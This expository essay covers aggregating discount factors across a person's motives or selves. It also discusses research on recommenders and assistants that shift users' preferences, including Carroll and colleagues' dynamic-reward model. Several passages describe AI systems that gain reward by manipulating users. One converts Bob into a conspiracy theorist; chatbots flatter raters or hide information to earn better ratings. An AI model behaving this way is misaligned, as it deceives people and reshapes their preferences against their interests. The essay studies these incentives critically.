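Jackson and Yariv also had 60 people at UCLA each make 38 choices on behalf of a group of three. Another participant, randomly assigned to one of the three roles, received the resulting payment. The researchers set each group member's discount factor by choosing how much cash a reward in each period was worth to that member. In one pair of choices, the members' payments in cents were as follows.

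| Option | Member with factor 0.2 | Member with factor 0.9 | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 now | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 next period | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 next period | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 in two periods | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

Someone who maximizes the total takes the 105 in the first choice and waits for the 160 in the second. More than a third of participants did this. Across all such pairs, 75% of participants were present-biased and only one participant was time-consistent. Just under a third chose as if only the total mattered, while the rest also seemed to dislike inequality.

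Nobody in the experiment waited for a reward, and in the main sessions participants saw only the payments, not the delays behind them. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that participants also never returned to an earlier decision, so the experiment can't show that they would abandon a plan. It does show that people choosing for a group usually give weight to more than one member, and the reversals follow mathematically from that weighting.

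### When does the theorem apply to one person?

Jackson and Yariv suggest that the members could be motives within one person. They cite brain studies in which several processes seem to respond differently to the timing of rewards. Those studies make the idea plausible, but they don't show that anyone contains a set of exponential discounters.

The theorem applies only if each motive or time-slice ranks whole streams. A wish to stay healthy plausibly does, since it concerns next year as well as tonight, but a time-slice that cares only about its own month does not. If every slice cares only about its own month, an engineer can give each month a fixed weight and add up the results, and the best plan in January will still be best in July.

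The weights must also be the same each time the person reconsiders. In the first example, the person changed course because each motive had half of the weight both at the start and in period two. Finally, the members must differ in how they discount. If two motives have the same discount factor but one favors reading and the other exercise, averaging their utilities is both efficient and consistent.

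### Letting the first slice decide

A person could avoid the conflict by always following one motive, or by letting their first time-slice make every decision. Bossert and Suzumura (2010), in *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice*, discuss a 1978 theorem by John Ferejohn and Talbot Page about an endless sequence of generations, which we can read as time-slices. The theorem keeps Arrow's conditions except his ban on dictators, and adds stationarity, which requires that if two streams of outcomes share a first period, removing it doesn't change their ranking. Any rule that meets all these conditions makes the first generation a dictator. A later generation can't be the dictator, because periods are removed only from the front.

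No rule meets all these conditions for every possible set of preferences. Bossert and Suzumura propose a milder condition that removes the first generation's preferences along with its period. They also assume that each generation cares only about its own period. Under these and other standard conditions, the only possible rule is a chronological dictatorship, in which the first generation's preferences decide, the second generation's count only if the first is indifferent, and so on. If this rule combined one person's monthly time-slices, starting in January, a slightly better January would outweigh any loss in the rest of their life.

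### Letting the weights shift

Millner and Heal argue that the impossibility depends on how Jackson and Yariv define time consistency. In Halevy's terms, their definition combines stationarity with time invariance, the requirement that the same question get the same answer whatever the date. A combination of members who discount differently can't be stationary, but it can still keep to its plans if we give up time invariance. For a weighted average, this requires member i's weight after τ periods to be

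w_i(τ) = w_i(0) δ_i^τ / Σ_j w_j(0) δ_j^τ

where δ_i is the member's discount factor. With factors of 0.5 and 0.9 and equal weights at the start, the impatient motive's weight falls to 36% after one period and 24% after two. In period two, 13.5 a period later is therefore worth 13.5 × (0.24 × 0.5 + 0.76 × 0.9), or about 10.9. That is more than 10, so the person waits as planned.

*On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá, 2018) shows that weights of this form also arise when members of a group share consumption and savings efficiently. The drawback is that the patient member gradually gains almost all the weight. In the example, the impatient motive has 0.3% of the weight after ten periods.

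Whether this is fair depends on the case. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal sums on their 60th birthday. Ada spends freely while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who still gives them equal weight and ignores the past would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would object. The shifting weights prevent this, because they are equivalent to giving each twin a constant weight and counting her utility from the day of the inheritance.

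A person's motives differ from the twins in ways that weaken this argument. The motives share one stream, so neither can save its own portion. The formula depends on how much time has passed rather than on what each motive has received, so a wish to play that the person has never indulged loses weight as fast as one they indulge every day. There may also be no natural starting date. An app that starts counting when someone signs up gives lasting authority to whatever balance of motives they happened to have that day.

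Millner and Heal find time invariance more plausible as a description of successive groups, such as generations deciding how much oil to extract, because past and future groups take no part in the current decision. Time-slices resemble those generations, while motives that persist throughout a person's life are more like the twins.

### Giving later selves a say

A third approach weakens the Pareto condition. Jackson and Yariv's version requires the combination to adopt any preference that all present members share. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, require this only when all future members share the preference too. Their members are successive generations, but they note that the members can also be read as a person's future selves.

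This makes exponential discounting possible, because next period's selves give next period its full weight. Suppose we want a combined discount factor of 0.95. The impatient motive gives next period a weight of 0.5 today, so we add its next-period self with a weight of 0.45, for a total of 0.95. The period after that gets 0.25 from today's self and 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 from next period's self, so we add that period's own self with a weight of 0.4275, for a total of 0.9025, or 0.95². Continuing this way gives the impatient motive and its future selves a combined factor of 0.95. The same method works for the patient motive, and two exponential discounters with the same factor are easy to average.

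Feng and Ke show that if exponential discounters have the same tastes, their combined discount factor only has to be higher than the least patient member's. If their tastes differ enough that none is a mixture of the others, it has to be higher than the most patient member's. The combination can then overrule every present member for the sake of selves who don't exist yet. Suppose a person has two motives, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9. Both prefer 10 now to 10.8 next period, since the later amount is worth 5.4 to one and 9.72 to the other. With a combined factor of 0.95, it is worth 10.26, so the person must wait.

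Feng and Ke describe a further difficulty caused by drift in their *Supplement to “Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto”* (2018). Only the first self cares about the first period, so its tastes alone determine what is good then, but later selves also care about later periods. If those selves have different tastes, no unchanging utility function can work for every period, even with only one motive. One solution is to let an outcome's utility depend on its date, but a reward fitted to undated choices cannot reflect that dependence.

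### Rewards that depend on history

Standard reinforcement learning gives an action the same reward whenever the agent takes it in the same situation. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves that such rewards generally can't combine objectives that discount differently. A non-Markovian reward depends on history as well as the current situation. The proof assumes that the agent follows expected utility, keeps to its plans, and is indifferent between two plans whenever they are equally good under every objective. By Harsanyi's theorem, the value of a plan must then be a weighted sum of its values under the separate objectives.

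Compare two plans that start with the same action. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences in their value to objectives 1 and 2 from the next step on. The total difference today is w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂, where the w's are weights and the γ's are discount factors. If the weights stay the same, the total difference at the next step is w₁D₁ + w₂D₂. For the agent to judge the plans the same way at both steps, there must be a combined factor γ for which

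w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ = γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

For this to hold for all plans, γ₁ and γ₂ must both equal γ. If the discount factors differ, the agent stays consistent only if the weights change from w₁ and w₂ to w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂ after the step. Apart from rescaling, this is Millner and Heal's rule.

Pitis illustrates the problem using an agent that chooses every day between work and play. Play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, while work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. The sum of the two objectives is 1.00 for playing forever, 3.00 for working forever, 3.20 for playing once and then working, and 3.18 for playing twice and then working. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing forever, which has the lowest value of the four plans.

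The solution is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor after each day. Rescaling the weights so that work keeps a constant reward and the combined discount factor is 0.9 gives the following numbers.

| Day | Reward for playing | Reward for working | Play today, then work | Work from today on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 3.20 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 2.98 | 3.00 |
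| 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2.85 | 3.00 |

The agent now plays on the first day and works from then on. It needs to store only one extra number per objective, not its whole history. When discount factors are constant, as they are here, that number depends only on how many days have passed, so counting the days would be enough. Pitis also allows discount factors that depend on the situation and the action, in which case the number also depends on the agent's past actions.

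This agent is consistent because it carries out the first day's plan forever, even if the person later comes to value play more. Pitis therefore proposes "historical discounting", which pulls each weight back toward its current value at every step:

new weight = η × (old weight × γ_i / γ) + (1 − η) × current weight

The first day's plan stays in force if η = 1, and each day starts afresh if η = 0. In Pitis's example, the person's preferences shift over the first ten days, and after that the person values playing only once every ten days.

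| η | Best behavior | Value by the first day's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 days, then every tenth day | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Play for 3 days, then every tenth day | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 days, then play every tenth day | 3.105 |
| 1 | Play once, then work forever | 3.200 |

When η is 0.9, the first self loses only 3% of the value it could have had, and later selves still get the occasional play they want. This is an attractive compromise, but the choice of η determines how much influence past selves have, as does the choice of decay rate for old data.

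### Scoring each moment alone

A reward model that scores each reply or activity without its date or history can't represent the best plan in the work and play example. If the scores are the same every day and there is a single discount factor, the best policy is to work every day or play every day, unless the two tie. Working every day is worth 3.00, so an engineer who chose the scores well would lose only 0.20 compared with the best plan. But a recommender that picked the higher score each day would always choose play and end up with 1.00.

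This matters only when choices have later consequences, as they do for an assistant that plans someone's studying or saving over several months. Such an assistant could keep a separate reward for each motive, with a weight that changes over time, instead of combining the rewards into one score.

Those separate rewards are hard to learn from a log, because one present-biased person and a mixture of two consistent motives can produce the same behavior. The difference matters if an engineer tries to correct for the apparent bias. In the first example, the average discounts the distant future at a rate close to the patient motive's 0.9. An engineer who treated the extra impatience as a mistake and used 0.9 throughout would give the patient motive all of the weight, although the person gave it only half.

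## What if the system changes the preferences it learns?

A recommender or assistant that someone uses every day can change what that person wants. If the system earns more reward from people who are easy to satisfy, training can teach it to make people easier to satisfy. An engineer deciding how to weight a person's different motives, or the same person at different times, usually takes the preferences as given and so doesn't account for this influence.

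### Rewards that depend on who is judging

Carroll and colleagues describe this situation with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has states, actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, and one reward function. The dynamic version adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change both the world and the person, with probability

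P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same event can score well with one version of a person and badly with another. Even if θ is made an input to a single reward function, someone must still decide whether to score a recommendation using the person's θ from before it, after it, or some other time.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the process is *normatively ambiguous*, and the model alone can't determine what the system should do.

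Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if it changes in any way how θ would probably develop, compared with doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under it influences the person, even if the influence is only a side effect of pursuing something else.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original views.

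| Who is judging | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

The original Bob never wants to see the content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, but the Bob who has become one always wants to see it. Suppose the system adds up Bob's satisfaction at each step, judged by his views at the time. The first recommendation lowers the total by 100, and every later one raises it by 100.

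| Number of steps | Always show the content | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

With three or more steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A stronger objection from him would only raise the number of steps needed. If the penalty for the first recommendation were 1,000 instead of 100, converting him would still be the best policy with 13 or more steps.

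A defender of this objective could say that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes the two Bobs' numbers are on the same scale and that a person's welfare is the sum of their satisfaction at each moment, and philosophers dispute both.

Another of their examples shows the problem with scales more clearly. A person's original self values being left alone at 5 and the system's intervention at 0. The intervention produces a changed self, who values them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer being left alone, by the same margin. Over three steps, leaving the person alone earns 15, while intervening twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system changes the person against the wishes of both selves because the changed self gives everything a higher score.

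If the engineer fitted these rewards to choices, the extra 20 points would be arbitrary, because choices reveal only differences in reward, as with Aneri's two careers. The system's incentive to change the person would then depend on a number that can't be learned from choices.

### Whose judgment should score each step?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies them to Bob, starting with his original views, and to Derek, whose case is adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he won't pursue it unless his assistant pushes him. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike being one.

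| Objective | Who judges | What happens to Bob | What happens to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step | Converted, given three or more steps | Left alone |
| Final | The person at the end | Converted | Pushed until the last step |
| Initial | The person at the start | Left alone | Pushed |
| Natural-shift | The person as they would have been by then without the system | Left alone | Pushed |
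| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, with influence forbidden | Left alone | Left alone |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Left alone | Pushed |
| Privileged | One version that the designer picks | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| Pareto-efficient | Every version, each with a veto | Left alone | Left alone |

The *real-time* objective judges each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment, including any the system has created. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks over time come close to this objective, since each click reflects what the person wants when they make it.

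The *final* objective judges everything by the preferences the person ends up with. It is even more permissive because Bob's original objection never counts, so a single step is enough for the objective to favor converting him. Training on human feedback can resemble this objective when people judge replies after reading them, since a chatbot can then earn a better rating by flattering the rater or hiding information. Hindsight is useful when the person has only learned more, but here the system also helps determine what the person comes to want.

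Under the *initial* objective, the system acts on the preferences a person started with, as when a developer fits a reward model once and then optimizes it for a long time. This can lock the person into those preferences. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, and if he changes his mind by chance, it converts him back. Refitting the reward later may not help, because by then he will ask for more of the same content. The system can also influence what a person wants, even though the objective ignores changes in preferences. It pushes Derek into poetry because he wanted that at first, then keeps him there although he now rates every step at −10.

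The *natural-shift* objective evaluates outcomes by the preferences the person would have had without the system, so people can still change their minds over time. But the system can't aim for any improvement that the person wouldn't have come to value on their own. The objective also fails in Derek's case, because he would have gone on dreaming of poetry if left alone.

*Constrained real-time* reward avoids these problems by allowing only policies that leave the person's preferences to develop as they would have anyway. In most of the examples, the only such policy is to do nothing. If θ includes beliefs, the constraint taken literally would even forbid teaching someone anything they wouldn't have learned on their own.

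The *myopic* objective follows the person's present preferences but ignores everything after the next step. It doesn't change the original Bob, but it keeps showing conspiracy content to a Bob who already believes it. A *privileged* objective works well if the designer picks the right version of the person to act as judge, but picking that version is the original problem. Even the right choice can lead the person away from the chosen self, as it would if the designer picked the Derek who wants to be a poet.

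The last objective considers only policies that no possible version of the person rates below inaction. Among these, it selects one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This allows some influence, as in the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Every possible Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so an assistant may push Taylor toward either career. Usually, though, the versions disagree and only inaction qualifies. Even versions that would exist only if the system created them can veto a policy. Bob's possible conspiracy-theorist self could block a filter that the original Bob wants, even though that self might never exist.

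No formula based only on these numbers can fully solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired, scrolling on her couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her. Once she is exercising, she wants the nudges, including on days when she is tired. Her case has exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Someone who thinks the system should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone must rely on a reason outside the numbers, perhaps that Bob's new views rest on false beliefs. Designers could add such facts to the model, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could collect all the relevant ones.

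### Why changing the horizon doesn't help

Another way to reduce influence is to shorten the horizon, which is how far ahead the system counts rewards. A system with a short horizon gains nothing from changing a person slowly, because the reward would come too late to count. But it also ignores delayed harms. Clickbait gets a click now and makes people trust the recommendations less later, so a system that counts rewards only one step ahead will choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

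A longer horizon can reveal such costs, but it also gives the system time to learn other strategies, such as building a compulsive habit. Carroll and colleagues prove a result for deterministic cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that maximizes real-time reward over a long enough horizon will always change the person.

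The two effects can combine. In one of their examples, changing a person takes two steps, each with a reward of -10, and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving them alone earns 1 every step. Changing the person earns more in total only when the horizon is 6 to 15 steps. An engineer who tested horizons of 5 and 16 would find no incentive for influence and could easily miss the range in between.

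A system's horizon can also be longer than it looks. Suppose a recommender always picks the video that it predicts will lead to the most watch time over the whole session, and its developer regularly retrains the predictor on new data. The recommender chooses one video at a time, but its predictions depend on what it will recommend next. Carroll and colleagues show that, with sufficiently accurate predictions, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning over the whole session. They caution that real recommenders make noisier predictions and that their users change.

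### Do recommenders change what people want?

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyzes a recommender that treats tastes as fixed even though its recommendations shift those tastes toward the items it shows. Under some conditions, it still learns what its users like. But a recommender that rarely explores beyond what has worked can polarize its users' preferences. The model assumes that tastes shift toward recommended items, so the result gives a reason to look for polarization but doesn't show how common it is.

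A 2022 paper by Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed that recommenders predict how they will change users' preferences and avoid undesirable changes. In simulations, the researchers inferred users' preferences from their histories and learned how those preferences changed. The method assumes we know how preferences lead to choices, which is hard to justify for people who also act on impulse.

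In Bob's example, suppose a penalty takes 90 points from the system for every later step at which Bob is a conspiracy theorist. Converting him then earns −100 + 10(H − 1) over H steps, which is always less than the 10H from doing nothing. But the same kind of penalty would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana, because it measures only how far a person has moved from where they would have been.

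Evidence from real users is harder to interpret. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a 2022 campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these videos higher for a random 10% of users until each user had received one. The analysis compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

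The boost raised the share of users who received a reminder from 2.3% to 18.5%. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and total use by 2.18%. The effect on total use disappeared after about six weeks, but late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had shown some people too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. The campaign showed them some, and the recommender then trained on their responses. In the eight weeks afterward, it recommended more videos about games, anime and sports, and fewer about books and cars. The changes were small. Games, for example, rose from 3.92% to about 4.07% of recommendations. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain the most.

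This is good evidence that a temporary change in what people see can affect later recommendations. It is weaker evidence for the proposed explanation, because the researchers didn't observe the recommender updating itself. They also can't rule out that the celebrities made people like the platform more in general, though live-stream viewing, which the campaign didn't target, did not increase. They expected the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

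If Luo and colleagues are right, the users' tastes may not have changed. An engineer who saw in a log that someone watched more game videos after April 2022 might infer drift or influence, when the recommender had only detected a taste the person already had. The study didn't measure welfare, so the extra viewing could reflect better recommendations, more temptation, or both.

### Five days with a personalized assistant

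In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied people's attitudes more directly. They had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned participants to a model with no personal information, one with summaries of their earlier conversations, or one with a profile based on a survey.

| Outcome | Change per session without personalization | Effect of personalization |
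|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the model | Rose by 0.15 points | None detected |
| Self-reported depth and intimacy of conversations | Rose by 0.11 points | None detected |
| Number of personal disclosures in messages | Rose by 0.16 | Rose by a further 0.10 per session with memory |
| Impossible suggestions accepted from the model | Measured once | None detected |
| Regret about sharing information or decisions | Measured once | None detected |

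The finding about the number of disclosures comes from an exploratory analysis with no correction for multiple tests. The null result for closeness is fairly informative. Average closeness was about 4.2 in all three groups, and the 95% confidence intervals exclude an average increase of more than about a third of a point from either kind of personalization. But five days is too short to rule out effects that build up over months. The topics were also assigned, so participants may have had less reason to become attached than people who choose to confide in an assistant.

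The changes over time are more relevant to influence. By the end, participants found it more acceptable to seek friendship from chatbots (up 0.47 points) and to tell them intimate things (up 0.74 points). Those in the memory group and the group without personalization also said they had become less comfortable asking other people for advice. The survey group showed no such drop. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model using a prepared profile seems more obviously a machine, so it replaces human advisers less easily, but they didn't test this.

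All three groups used an AI model, so the study can't show what would have happened without one. The changes may come from using the model, from answering the same questions every day, or from thinking about relationships for a week. A better comparison would include people who answered the questions without talking to a model. *Constructive Alignment* cites a study closer to that design, in which some Americans, chosen at random, gave up Facebook before the 2018 election. They became less politically polarized and reported higher well-being. But the experiment removed friends' posts along with the algorithm that ranks them, so it can't isolate the algorithm's effect.

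### When is a change legitimate?

People often want a tutor or therapist to change them, so forbidding all influence would make some assistants much less valuable. *Reflective endorsement* allows a change if the person approves of it afterward. *Constructive Alignment* turns this into a constraint by limiting how dissatisfied the person may be when they look back at the end. This test is too weak on its own, because Bob approves of having become a conspiracy theorist, and the version of Alice who is happily eating badly approves of how she changed. Requiring approval beforehand would protect Bob, but it would also prevent the trainer from nudging Diana.

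A second approach judges the process that produced the change. *Constructive Alignment* requires that a system not increase, on average, the factual errors in beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This explains why Bob and Diana seem different despite having the same numbers, since conspiracy content gives Bob false beliefs and exercise gives Diana none. The requirement also allows a system to change preferences by correcting such errors. *Constructive Alignment* reports that some students' preferences about education rested on inaccurate theories and changed when the students learned more accurate ones.

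But a system can change people without telling them anything false. It can show only the true stories that favor one side, or build a habit. For example, a feed of short, stimulating videos might gradually make someone lose interest in longer ones. To cover such cases, *Constructive Alignment* also limits the size and speed of influence. If π is the system's policy and π₀ is a baseline policy, influence at time t is

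Δ(t) = distance between the average θ under π and the average θ under π₀

The system must keep Δ(t) below a limit at every step and keep its sum over all steps below a total budget. The baseline can be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.

Comparing averages can miss large changes. Suppose a political opinion runs from −1 to 1 and a person would stay at 0 without the system. If a recommender is equally likely to push them to −0.8 or 0.8, the average is still 0, so the formula detects no influence. It could therefore miss the kind of polarization that Lankireddy and colleagues study. The definition that Carroll and colleagues use would detect this polarization because it compares the full range of possible outcomes.

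Two further constraints are that the system should avoid setting a person's immediate wants against their goals, identity and values, and that it should keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. The first constraint is risky by itself, because a system could also end Alice's inner conflict by making her care less about her health. The constraints work better together, since a change that passes one may fail another. The paper only sketches how to govern the way preferences form, and it leaves open how to measure θ or set any of the limits.

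### Whose values does the test contain?

Critics can object that every test of legitimate change depends on the designer's values, because the designer chooses the baseline, the limits, and which beliefs count as mistaken. Even a baseline of doing nothing requires a choice about what counts as doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues, in one example, treat showing news instead of clickbait as inaction, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. *Constructive Alignment* accepts the objection and gives a harder case. If someone is already addicted, limiting how far a system may move them from their current path could preserve the addiction.

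The best reply is that ignoring influence also involves a value judgment. A developer who maximizes clicks over time gives authority to whoever is clicking, including people whose tastes the system has changed, while one who optimizes a single early reward model gives it to the person as they were at the start. Carroll and colleagues compare leaving influence out of the model to the idea that an algorithm is fair if it never sees a person's race or sex. In both cases, the effect continues but becomes harder to detect and correct.

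Although no option is neutral, designers could leave some of these choices to the person. Someone might ask a tutor to help them enjoy mathematics but resent a shopping app that changed their tastes. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't directly represent such preferences about being influenced, because its reward functions score events but not changes from one reward function to another. They suggest extending it to do so. Designers would still have to choose between a person's earlier and later wishes about change, since Bob's would differ before and after his conversion.
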